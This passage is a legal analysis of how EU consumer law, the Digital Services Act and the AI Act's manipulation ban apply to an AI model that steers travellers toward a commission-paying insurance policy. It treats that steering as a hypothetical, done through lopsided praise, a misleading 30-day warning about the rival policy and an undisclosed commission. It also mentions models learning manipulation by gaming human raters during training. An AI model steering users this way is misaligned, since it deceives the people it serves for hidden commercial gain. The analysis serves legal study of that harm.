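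Authorities have continued to cite cognitive biases in their reasoning. In June 2026 the AGCM (2026) fined the retailer Deghi €2 million for countdown timers that restarted with the same discount. It said the timers exploited the "scarcity heuristic", people's tendency to want what is about to run out. But the deadlines were also false, so the case doesn't show that exploiting a bias is enough to make a practice unfair when everything the seller says is true.

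### What remains open for conversations

Compass Banca concerned two offers presented at the same time. An AI assistant can also adapt its steering during a conversation, because it writes each message after reading the user's last one. It can return to policy A, answer every doubt about it and leave doubts about policy B unanswered. Article 9 lists timing and persistence among the signs of an aggressive practice, but the Court didn't have to decide how much persistence in a conversation amounts to pressure.

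The Court also did not decide how the law treats framing that changes a choice without creating a false belief. Compass Banca's customers had supposedly come to believe, wrongly, that the loan required the insurance, whereas someone who reads a warm description of A might just like A more. The Court's wording about affecting a person's consent seems broad enough to cover this under the general clause. But when the Court sent the case back, it discussed only misleading and aggressive practices, so an authority that relied on the general clause alone would be making an untested argument.

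It is also unclear what evidence would "duly establish" a distortion. The book-buying experiment seems like a good candidate, because telling the assistant to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, and the participants were regular readers rather than unusually gullible people. But the operator could argue that about two-thirds of users would have made the same kind of choice anyway, so the typical consumer was unaffected. Affecting a significant minority would be enough under US law, whereas the EU test concerns the "typical reaction" of the average consumer, and the Directive's preamble says that this is not a statistical test. National judges have to use their own judgment, so an experiment could inform their decision without settling it.

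Personalisation raises a further difficulty, since a user's conversation with a chatbot may be unlike anyone else's. The European Commission's *Guidance on the interpretation and application of Directive 2005/29/EC* (2021) suggests that a court can judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the single person who received it. That approach would suit chatbots, but the guidance does not bind courts, and Compass Banca describes the average consumer as an objective standard, independent of what a particular person knows.

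The Italian court also asked whether the authority had wrongly made the bank prove its innocence, but the CJEU found it unnecessary to answer. Emiliou thought the burden of proof stays with the authority. The directive's preamble lets national law decide who bears it, so the answer may vary between countries.

### The two insurance answers

Version one, with its 30-day warning about B alone, probably breaches Article 6. The warning suggests a difference that doesn't exist, and it concerns how the insurance performs, which is one of its main characteristics. It also probably breaches Article 7, because someone comparing the two needs to know that they are equally slow. The authority would have to show that the average consumer would be likely to choose A as a result. The operator would probably contest this point hardest, since some buyers care only about price.

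Under US law, the case against version two, the lopsided description, depends mostly on whether readers wrongly conclude that B covers less. Under Article 7, the authority can argue that the assistant left out the most useful fact in the comparison, that the cover is equal. It doesn't have to show that anyone believed otherwise, because a traveller who doesn't know whether the €14 buys anything can't make an informed decision.

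Article 7 also limits what traders must disclose. In International Harvester, the FTC feared that a duty to disclose would have no such limit. Article 7 covers only the information that the average consumer needs in the context, and it allows for the constraints of the medium, which are slight in a chat.

The operator would reply that it described both policies truthfully and that nothing obliges a seller to write a balanced review. A court could agree, finding that the equal cover was apparent from the price and the policy documents, especially if the assistant linked to both. The authority would answer that Article 7 also covers material information that a trader provides in an unclear or untimely way, and that a user who asks for a comparison shouldn't have to assemble it from two contracts.

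Emphasis alone can also mislead. Hinrichs and De Hert read Compass Banca's reference to an earlier case, *Canal Digital Danmark*, as confirming that this is so even when the trader has met all its information duties. In that case a television company promoted its monthly charge and gave less prominence to a second charge due every six months. The comparison is of limited help to an authority, because the emphasis there could make viewers underestimate the price, while in version two it may only create a preference.

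Both versions hide the commission, so the rule on commercial intent in Article 7 may apply. As under US law, much depends on whether the setting makes the sales purpose obvious. Users may know that the company behind a general assistant has to make money somehow without knowing that it makes money when they choose A. If the assistant also gives the impression that it picked A on its merits, the company may breach Article 6 by deceiving users about its motives.

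Suppose the operator corrects this. The assistant says once, clearly, that the cover is the same, that both insurers can take 30 days and that it earns a commission on A, but it keeps praising A. Articles 6 and 7 would then have little left to apply to, so the authority would need the general clause. It would have to say what professional diligence requires of an AI adviser, a trade with hardly any settled practice, and then show distortion under the Compass Banca standard. The weak effect of labels in the book-buying experiment suggests that such an assistant could still steer people, but the authority's case would be hard to win.

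### Disguised advertising and paid ranking

Under the blacklist, the authority would not have to prove any effect on consumers. One entry prohibits using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make that clear. The entry was written with newspapers and magazines in mind, but the guidance also applies it online. Readers may mistake an assistant's recommendation for independent advice, as they may with a paid article. But a private answer to one person is not obviously "editorial content in the media", and courts tend to read the blacklist narrowly because any practice on it is automatically unfair.

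The entry on paid ranking is a better fit. Since a 2019 amendment, traders who provide results in response to a consumer's online search query must clearly disclose any paid advertisement or payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The Directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. Giving A a long paragraph and B a single line looks very much like giving A more prominence, even if B comes first.

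The operator would have two good objections. First, if the user has already named both policies, the question may not be a search query. The entry applies much more naturally to someone who asks the assistant to find travel insurance and receives a list. Second, the payment must be *specifically* for higher ranking. Under the amendment's preamble, an increased commission can count if it leads to a higher ranking, but a general listing fee normally doesn't. A contract that paid the operator more for promoting A would therefore be strong evidence. A standard commission that every seller could offer, with no promise attached, would be weaker evidence, though the operator's own instruction to favour whoever pays might connect the commission to the ranking.

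Even where the entry applies, it requires only disclosure. The operator could comply by marking A as a paid result without changing the wording of either description.

### Does a trusted assistant have power over its user?

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The trader doesn't have to use or threaten force.

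A lender has obvious power over someone who needs money because it can refuse the loan. An assistant has a different kind of power, because it can use what the user has told it, and its operator may know which arguments have worked on thousands of other people. Wiggin (2022), a law firm, notes that the Commission's guidance recognizes this sort of advantage. Traders can use aggregated data and constant testing to develop "personalised persuasion practices", often without consumers fully realizing it, and these practices may be manipulative.

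However, users can close the window or ask another assistant, and nobody depends on a chatbot for travel insurance as a borrower depends on a bank. Trust makes people easier to persuade, but persuading someone who trusts you is not necessarily an exercise of power. The argument that a chatbot has power over its user seems stronger for a companion chatbot that a lonely person talks to every day than for a shopping assistant that someone uses twice a year.

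Even if a court accepted that an assistant had power, the authority would still have to find that it applied pressure. In its earlier *Orange Polska* decision, the CJEU considered a courier who delivered a telephone contract to the customer's home and waited for a signature. The Court did not consider this aggressive in itself, but it could become so if, for example, the courier insisted that any delay would mean worse terms. An assistant that kept telling a hesitant user to buy now would be similar to that insistent courier, even if the price really was about to rise.

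Personal misfortune could also matter, because Article 9 refers to a trader that knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Emiliou thought this could include a lender that mentions possible health problems while selling insurance. If a user told the assistant about a recent cancer diagnosis and it kept mentioning the cost of hospital treatment abroad, the practice might be aggressive even if every word were true. Neither version of the insurance example contains anything like this, so the aggressive-practice rules would probably not apply.

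### What an authority does not have to prove

Article 11 requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. An authority therefore doesn't have to add up the €14 overpayments or find that anyone instructed the assistant to mislead people. Even if the slant came from training and the operator didn't expect it, the authority could order the operator to end it. A later amendment also provides for compensation, but consumers who seek it have to show that the practice harmed them.

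The authority must still prove what the assistant told people and that it was likely to affect their decisions. Article 12 lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This is a powerful tool against an operator whose assistant says that A pays claims faster. It would not help against the operator in version one, who would hand over B's policy document, which confirms that claims can take 30 days.

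An authority might use Article 12 to demand evidence for the *implied* claim that A is faster. The article does not clearly rule that out, but the authority would first have to prove most of its case without it, by establishing that the assistant gave the warning and that the average consumer would infer from it that A is faster. The power to demand evidence is more useful for claims about the adviser, such as "we compare policies impartially". An operator that favours A for the commission would struggle to support that claim.

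### Italy's case against DeepSeek

In June 2025 the Italian authority announced one of the first uses of unfair-practice law against a general chatbot. It objected that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, hadn't adequately warned users about its chatbot's hallucinations. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure*, the only notice in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the conversation was in Italian.

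DeepSeek avoided a ruling by offering changes, which the authority made binding before closing the case, as Reuters reported in *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). The authority's later statement, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), also covers similar cases against Mistral, a French AI company, and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. It says the companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before sign-up. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. The authority made no finding of infringement in any of the cases. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies were not fined, but risk both a fine and a reopened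 case if they break their commitments.

The authority also had to address the argument that the Digital Services Act applied instead. According to *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the authority responded that the Act would not automatically cover DeepSeek even if it were an online search engine, and that the Act in any case leaves consumer protection law intact.

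The warnings would not help the person who buys policy A, because neither version of the assistant's answer contains a false statement. The authority's reasoning is more relevant because, according to PPC Land, it treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the user pays nothing. An authority could apply the same reasoning to a hidden commission and argue that people would not have consulted the assistant, or not in the same way, had they known who paid for its advice. It might then avoid the harder question of which policy each person would have bought.

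It would also need much less evidence about individual chats. Anyone who opened DeepSeek could see that the Italian warning was missing, and anyone who opens the insurance assistant can check whether it discloses a commission. The lopsided wording, however, appears only in the answers. Because the companies settled, no court has tested the authority's reasoning.

### Is every online consumer vulnerable?

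Article 5 gives extra protection to identifiable groups who are particularly vulnerable to a practice because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. In 2022 Natali Helberger and other consumer-law scholars argued that this approach is outdated because digital markets make practically everyone vulnerable. A shop that collects data on its customers and controls what they see can learn when and how each one is easiest to influence, and can even create new weaknesses. This vulnerability comes from the relationship with the trader, so well-educated adults have it too.

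An AI assistant fits this description better than most websites. Users tell it what they want, what they can afford and what worries them, and it can use all of that in its next reply. In the book-buying experiment, this kind of personalization was among the strategies most closely linked to people choosing a sponsored book.

The usual reply is that if everyone counted as vulnerable, the test would no longer identify the people who need special protection. The average-consumer standard exists partly to keep the law proportionate. Emiliou traces the concept to cases in which the Court weighed the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods, and the Commission's guidance excludes only the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer". If online buyers in general counted as vulnerable, a court might have to treat any well-designed shop as a potential exploiter, and traders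 would have little idea what they could safely do.

That reply is right about the benchmark but exaggerates the consequences. Even when a consumer is vulnerable, the Directive prohibits a practice only if it is also misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, and likely to distort a decision, so an attractive shop would not become illegal. The stronger objection is that treating every consumer as vulnerable doesn't help a judge distinguish a travel assistant that remembers that a user hates paperwork from one that uses the same fact to frighten the user away from policy B.

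Emiliou's approach seems more practical. He would treat the average consumer as rational in some situations and less so in others, depending on factors such as the product's complexity and the pressure on the buyer. A court could then accept that people comparing insurance in a chat rarely check the assistant's work, without ruling on online shoppers in general. The CJEU left room for this by allowing "more realistic" considerations, but it didn't take up the argument for universal vulnerability, as Hinrichs and De Hert point out. They suggest that a future Digital Fairness Act, meant to protect consumers against specific vulnerabilities online, may provide further guidance. For now, an authority has to show that steering not covered by the blacklist would distort the decision of a reasonably observant person.

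## The decision against X: whether the Digital Services Act's design rule covers conversation

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers who are deciding about a product. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects anyone who uses an online platform. Because Article 25 prohibits manipulation as well as deception, it seems better suited to steering with true statements, but it binds only online platforms and does not apply to practices that the Directive covers. The first decision to enforce it concerned X's blue checkmark, not a conversation.

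### Article 25, clause by clause

Under Article 25(1), providers of online platforms must not "design, organise or operate their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates" users or "otherwise" materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Deceiving people means giving them a false belief, but manipulation and distortion, as ordinarily understood, don't require one. The Act doesn't define either term. Because the duty covers how providers "operate" an interface, it applies to the interface's day-to-day running as well as its layout.

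Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a provider can break the rule without meaning to. It targets designs that direct users towards actions that benefit the provider but may not be in the users' interests. Its examples include presenting choices in a non-neutral way, making some choices harder than others, and nudging people into decisions on transactions. It also protects legitimate advertising that complies with EU law. A court can use the recital to interpret Article 25, but the recital can't add a prohibition.

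Article 25(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices and names three:

- giving some choices more prominence when asking the user for a decision
- asking again after the user has already chosen, especially with pop-ups
- making a service harder to cancel than to join

In version two, the assistant describes policy A at length and policy B in one flat line, so it can fairly be said to give one choice more prominence. But the wording concerns a platform that asks the user to decide, and here the user asked the assistant. The wording would fit better if the assistant ended with "Shall I book A for you?" The three practices are also only suggested subjects for guidelines, and the Commission had issued no such guidelines when it fined X.

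### What was deceptive about the checkmark

Twitter, as X was then called, launched verified accounts in 2009 after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued the site, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision*. Twitter confirmed that an account belonged to a well-known person or organisation, then put a blue badge with a white checkmark beside the name. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. Impostors promptly bought badges for accounts in the names of LeBron James, the drug company Eli Lilly and others. The company paused the scheme after two days and relaunched it a month later with extra checks, such as requiring a confirmed phone number.

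The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) starts from what users had learned the verification badge meant. For more than 13 years, it had meant that Twitter had checked who ran an account. X kept the badge, and words such as "This account is verified", but made the checks much weaker. The Commission estimated from X's own figures that reviewers spent on average no more than 53 to 79 seconds per application. Even an openly fictitious account could get a badge. Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, required an identity document for their paid badges, which gave users further reason to trust the symbol.

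The Commission also cited a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the badge still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small and American, and that nobody had tested what the average EU user believed. The Commission replied that it did not need consumer tests to establish a straightforward infringement, and pointed out that under the Directive, too, the average-consumer test is not statistical. It had nevertheless criticized X for not running any tests of its own.

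X had published a help page that explained the new meaning, but users needed three clicks to reach it from a post. Germany's regulator at first considered the explanation transparent, but the Commission disagreed. It also gave little weight to press coverage, which was mostly in English. By the same reasoning, an operator could not correct a misleading recommendation by disclosing only on a help page several clicks away that it earns a commission.

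One part of the decision, about replies from paying subscribers, comes closer to what an assistant does. X made these replies more visible without telling other users that payment was the reason. In the European Commission's view, this suggested that X's normal ranking had put them there, for example because people had engaged with them. The replies themselves could be true. An assistant that recommends policy A because it brings in a sales commission may similarly suggest that it chose A on its merits. But the Commission used the paid boost to strengthen its case about the badge, so the decision doesn't establish that hidden promotion alone breaches Article 25.

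### The fine and the appeals

The European Commission fined X €120 million, including €45 million for the badge. The rest was for an inadequate advertising archive and for obstructing researchers who wanted data. The Commission counted the Act's newness in X's favour. It also told X to stop describing accounts as verified without a reliable check, to explain the badge more prominently, and to end the misleading boost.

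The US House Judiciary Committee made the full text of the decision public for the first time in late January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X's companies and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. One of the companies, X.AI Holdings, argues that the Commission stretched "free and informed decisions" to cover users' general perception of a service and disregarded the Act's aim of promoting free speech (EUR-Lex, 2026, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*).

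In September the US government applied to intervene on X's side (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission responded that it was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

X had meanwhile offered changes to the badge, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026). The plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers only advertising and research data, so it doesn't show whether those changes satisfied the Commission.

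### A false belief without a false sentence

X could argue that the badge was accurate, because its help page said the checkmark meant that an account had an active subscription and met X's eligibility requirements, and the accounts did. The European Commission considered what users would take the badge to mean, and it was enough that the design suggested the old kind of vetting. As in Kraft, wording that the company could defend as accurate left people with a false belief. Article 25 therefore doesn't seem to require a literally false statement.

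But the decision does depend on the false belief that X had meaningfully vetted the accounts. The Commission didn't have to decide whether X had manipulated anyone, and it set out no test for manipulation. Its reasoning would apply to version one, because the 30-day warning about B leaves users with a false belief about A. It would apply to version two only if the flat line made users think that B covered less. That would hardly be a straightforward infringement, so the Commission would probably need the kind of survey it didn't use in X's case.

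### Is a chatbot an online platform?

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A standalone chatbot writes a private reply to one person, so the insurance assistant probably isn't a platform. If a chatbot service also let users publish their conversations, that part of it might be a platform.

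Search engines have their own definition, which covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive that classification, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They add that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people can also chat without searching the web, and that the Commission may later designate the chat function separately.

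The designation puts OpenAI in the Act's strictest tier, but apparently not under Article 25. That Article binds all platforms except those run by small companies, and doesn't mention search engines. This is arguable because, as *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out, the Act never says which of its three basic types of service a search engine belongs to. Platforms belong to the hosting type. A search engine that also hosted and spread its users' content might also count as a platform, but the Commission would take a considerable risk by basing a fine on the Act's silence.

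From January 2027, OpenAI will instead have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, undergo independent audits and keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. These risks include harm to fundamental rights such as consumer protection. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess too. The Commission could then ask whether advertising distorts ChatGPT's recommendations. But this duty concerns how a company manages large-scale risks and doesn't prohibit a one-sided answer about two insurance policies.

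### Is an answer part of the interface?

The Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. An assistant is software, but the sentences it writes might be either part of the interface or content that the interface displays.

Both sides of the debate over whether the design rule covers conversation could cite the X decision. The European Commission treated words as part of X's interface, and one of its remedies concerns what X says in text. But the Commission also stressed that it was judging the badge, not the truth of what badge holders posted. An operator would have a weak argument if it compared its assistant's answers to those posts, because users write the posts, while the operator's own system writes the answers. A better objection is that X showed everyone the same badge, whereas an assistant's answers vary.

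As in a US deception case, a regulator could look at the assistant's standing instructions instead. An instruction to describe commission-paying products warmly and others flatly affects how the assistant presents every choice, much as a ranking rule does. Giving such an instruction looks like a way to "operate" an interface. A chat also has few buttons or menus to regulate, so if Article 25 did not cover how an assistant presents options in words, a platform could avoid much of the rule by replacing a page of options with a conversation.

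The Commission accepted one limit, that Article 25 should not burden design elements of minor relevance to a service's core functioning. This would help the provider of a parcel-tracking assistant that occasionally recommends a suitcase, but it wouldn't help much if the assistant's main job were recommending products.

### What Article 25(2) excludes

Article 25(2) excludes practices covered by the Directive or by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Promoting policy A to a traveller is an ordinary commercial practice under the Directive, so the design rule seems not to cover the insurance example at all.

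Article 25 excludes practices "covered" by the Directive, so its reach depends on what that word means. If it means every practice that the Directive regulates, including those it permits, then a lopsided recommendation with a clear notice about the commission could be lawful under the Directive and also outside Article 25. If it means only practices that the Directive prohibits, Article 25 could apply to practices that the Directive permits. Recital 67 gives the narrower exclusion some support, because its example of nudging people into transactions would be an odd one if Article 25 excluded every consumer purchase. But the broader exclusion is closer to the ordinary meaning of "covered", and it stops Article 25 from prohibiting sales methods that the Directive allows.

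In the X case, the European Commission reasoned that because of the exclusion, the "decisions" in Article 25 must go beyond the economic decisions that the Directive protects, to decisions such as whether an account is authentic. The Commission applied the rule even though X made money from the badge, so a commercial motive evidently isn't enough to trigger the exclusion. Article 25 also protects users who aren't consumers. It might protect a company that asked a marketplace's assistant to compare insurance for its staff, although the Directive wouldn't.

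In its case against DeepSeek, the Italian authority treated the choice to use a free chatbot as a commercial decision. If courts adopt this broad reading, the Directive will cover some choices that might otherwise have fallen under Article 25.

The GDPR exclusion raises a similar problem. An assistant that uses a person's health worries to promote policy A is processing personal data. If that alone triggered the exclusion, Article 25 would hardly apply to personalized services. It seems more sensible to exclude only conduct that data protection law addresses, such as pressing users to consent to tracking.

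### Built-in and standalone assistants

Article 25 already binds the provider of a marketplace or social network, so the provider can't avoid the rule just because a chatbot on its own would not be a platform. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the Act if companies integrated them into a service the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

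The provider might argue that its assistant is a separate service within the same app. The Commission sometimes distinguishes between parts of an app. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. This argument could work for a general chatbot with its own tab, but it is much less convincing for an assistant that recommends the marketplace's own listings.

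| Assistant | Does Article 25 bind the provider? | What could remain after the Directive's exclusion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone insurance assistant | Probably not | Nothing, because Article 25 doesn't apply |
| ChatGPT | Apparently not, as a search engine | Nothing, unless part of it counts as a platform |
| Assistant in a marketplace | Yes, unless a small company runs it | Mainly advice to business buyers |
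| Assistant in a social network | Yes, unless a small company runs it | Advice on matters such as news, politics and which accounts to trust |

Article 25 is therefore most useful when the user isn't buying anything. Suppose a social network tells its assistant to favour accounts that pay for a subscription. During a flood, a user asks which of two accounts to rely on for news. The assistant describes the subscriber's record warmly and accurately, describes the other account in one flat sentence, and doesn't mention the payment. As in the X case, the user is judging an account's reliability, and a hidden payment affects what the user sees.

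### How far the rule could stretch

A lawyer could argue that Article 25 extends to shopping advice because it prohibits manipulation separately from deception, so manipulation should mean something more than creating a false belief. The lawyer could also cite Recital 67, which is aimed at non-neutral choices that benefit the provider at the user's expense, and argue that an assistant's wording in a chat can steer users as colours and buttons do on a page. If Article 25(2) excludes only what the Directive prohibits, a marketplace could breach Article 25 with version two even after clearly disclosing its commission.

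A lawyer for the marketplace would answer that no recommendation is neutral, because recommending one product means preferring it to others. If emphasis alone were manipulation, companies would risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover under a standard they could not predict. The listed examples mostly concern prompts, defaults and cancellation, and the recital protects legitimate advertising. Article 25(2) also leaves selling to consumers to the EU's existing directive on that subject.

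For shopping advice, the marketplace has the better argument. The marketplace can rely on the ordinary meaning of "covered" alone, while its opponent has to show that the advice is manipulative, that conversation is part of the interface, and that the exclusion doesn't apply. The planned Digital Fairness Act may be a more promising source of rules on commercial dark patterns.

The case for coverage is stronger in the flood example, because the Commission has already accepted that judging an account is a decision that Article 25 protects. The General Court could still reject that view. If it agrees with X.AI Holdings that a user's perception isn't a decision, a regulator would have to show that the assistant's answer affected a more definite choice, such as which account to follow.

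## The AI Act's ban on manipulation, read through the Commission's guidelines

The design rule in the Digital Services Act binds only online platforms and leaves most selling to consumer law. The manipulation ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has neither limit, so it covers a standalone insurance assistant as well as one inside a marketplace. Breaking the ban carries the AI Act's highest fines. But unlike EU consumer law, the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

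The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official reading of the ban. They aren't binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means, but they show enforcement authorities how the Commission understands the ban. In paragraph 57, the Commission argues for a narrow reading of all the Article 5 prohibitions, partly because the fines are so high.

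### The conditions

An authority must establish every condition in Article 5(1)(a) and a plausible causal chain from the technique to the distorted behaviour to the harm.

| Condition | How the Commission reads it | Paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Covers both providers and deployers | 60–62 |
| The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | One technique is enough, and no human has to intend it | 63–75 |
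| The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision | The impact must be substantial, but a likely impact is enough | 76–84 |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Requires a plausible link to the technique | 77, 84 |
| The result is significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Depends on severity, scale, duration and who suffers it | 85–97 |

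The Commission counts four conditions because it treats the changed decision as part of the distortion. It helps to separate the two, since a badly informed person may buy what they would have bought anyway.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The Act doesn't define any of the techniques. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as influence that operates beyond conscious awareness, and most of its examples are things people can't properly perceive, such as images that flash by too quickly to register. "Misdirection", an example in paragraph 65 of its guidelines, is closer to sales talk. The system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A regulator might argue that a long, warm description of policy A keeps people from noticing policy B.

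The operator would reply that the user can read every word about both policies. The regulator could answer that people may notice the words without noticing the influence, as most participants did in the book-buying experiment. The Commission's wording somewhat supports that answer, because it refers to people who remain unaware of the influence or how it works. But on that reading, much subtle advertising would be subliminal, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow ban.

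The category of purposefully manipulative techniques fits truthful steering better. Paragraph 67 defines these as techniques that are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or the person's circumstances. The definition doesn't require false information. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual, and all of those messages could be true.

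Paragraph 70 defines deceptive techniques as those that present "false or misleading information" with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Information can mislead without being false, so this definition can also cover true statements. In paragraph 80, the Commission adds that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That point concerns consumer law, which the Commission uses to interpret "distortion", but there is little reason to think it meant something narrower by "misleading" in paragraph 70.

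The 30-day warning about policy B is therefore probably a deceptive technique, because it makes users think that A pays faster. The lopsided description is deceptive only if users take it to mean that B covers less. If it only makes them like A more, an authority would have to classify it as purposefully manipulative instead. Silence about the commission does not fit easily under "presenting" information, but it may make the assistant's recommendation misleading by suggesting that it chose A on its merits.

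Paragraph 73 of the guidelines suggests that the ban may not cover a system that hallucinates, particularly if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it away from sensitive uses such as health. An accidental falsehood may therefore not count as a deceptive technique, although a careful arrangement of true statements does.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

According to paragraph 69 of the European Commission's guidelines, a system can manipulate "purposefully" even if nobody meant it to, because Article 5 concerns what a system does. A system may learn manipulation because its training data contain many examples of it, or because it can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback by manipulating the people who rate its answers. Liang and colleagues found that such training made paltering more common, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

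If an operator sets only a sales target and the model slants its wording, as models did in the *JANUS* tests, the operator can't escape the ban simply by blaming the model. Under paragraph 82, the system itself, not just the company behind it, can pursue the objective of distorting behaviour. A distorting effect is enough even without that objective.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from manipulation the system has learned. An operator could call its assistant's flat descriptions of B a by-product of training. That would be believable if the operator had tested for bias and found little, but much less believable if the assistant reliably gave flat descriptions of whichever product earned no commission.

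### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission distinguishes from manipulation by several features of the interaction (guidelines, paragraphs 127 to 133).

| Feature | Persuasion | Manipulation | The insurance assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness (128) | Explains the system's objectives and gives relevant, accurate information | Usually covert | Gives accurate information but hides the commission |
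| Interests (129) | Benefits both sides | Often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense | Earns a commission while the user pays €14 more |
| Awareness (130) | The person knows about the attempt and can freely choose it | The person doesn't know about the technique or its impact | The user may think the advice is neutral |
| Compliance (131) | Follows laws that protect transparency and fairness | Often gets round them | Probably breaches consumer law in version one, but perhaps not in version two |

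Both versions look more like manipulation than persuasion on openness, interests and awareness, and the accuracy of their statements doesn't change that. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. That example involves no false description of the product or the price.

Still, the Commission's ideal persuader is much more scrupulous than an ordinary seller. Few advertisers explain their objectives or help people weigh the alternatives, and the Commission accepts in paragraph 133 that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. Version two is somewhere in the wide area this leaves between ideal persuasion and clear manipulation.

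If the lopsided description is lawful under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the operator could also use paragraph 131 to present that as a sign of lawful persuasion. The AI Act is therefore not a promising way to prohibit sales talk that consumer law permits.

Disclosing the commission would help too, though it might not be a complete defence. Following the Act's preamble, the Commission says in paragraph 68 of its guidelines that the ban can cover influence that people know about but can't control or resist. An authority might cite the book-buying experiment, in which labels had little measurable effect. But 44.5% of the people who saw the labels chose an unsponsored book, so the assistant was far from impossible to resist.

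### Impairment and the changed decision

Under paragraph 78, a material distortion must substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. Paragraph 79 sets a demanding standard for an informed decision. The person must know the options, their risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". In both versions, a user who doesn't know that the assistant favours A is missing the last of these. Version one also gives the user a false idea of A's drawbacks, and version two leaves out the fact that the cover is equal.

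The operator could reply, as it would in the US, that users can see the prices and read both policies. That is a decent answer to version two but a weaker one to version one, because a user who thinks the assistant has already listed the drawbacks has less reason to look for more.

Authorities normally judge manipulation by its effect on an average individual in the targeted group. But in paragraph 81 of its guidelines, the European Commission allows them to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is so personalised that an average means little. This helps in assessing conversations with an AI, because each one is different.

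The authority must separately show that the steering changed decisions, because some users would have bought A anyway. It doesn't have to wait until everyone has bought, since good indications that an effect is likely are enough under paragraph 84. These can come from scientific methods and from information about how the system affects people in practice. The obvious evidence would be an experiment like the book-buying one, run on the operator's own assistant with these two policies. If choices shifted by anything like the 34 percentage points in the original experiment, the authority could probably meet this condition for either version.

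### Is a €14 loss significant?

Article 5(1)(a) covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The European Commission gives few financial examples for this ban, and the main one is a chatbot offering fraudulent products that cause significant financial harm (paragraph 89). Policy A is a genuine product that costs €14 more than it needs to, which is an annoyance for almost any traveller.

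An authority could try adding up the losses, which came to €280,000 in the earlier example of 20,000 affected buyers. Article 5(1)(a) gives this approach some support because it refers to significant harm to a "group of persons". In paragraph 92, the Commission also treats the number of people affected as relevant to significance. And the ban applies to systems, so it is natural to ask how much harm a whole system does, not just one chat.

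Paragraph 91 is the main obstacle. The Commission says that whether harm is significant depends on the facts, then adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". Read together, the two paragraphs seem to mean that the number of people affected can make a serious harm more serious, but cannot make a trivial loss significant. Under the FTC's unfairness test, by contrast, a small harm to many people expressly counts as substantial.

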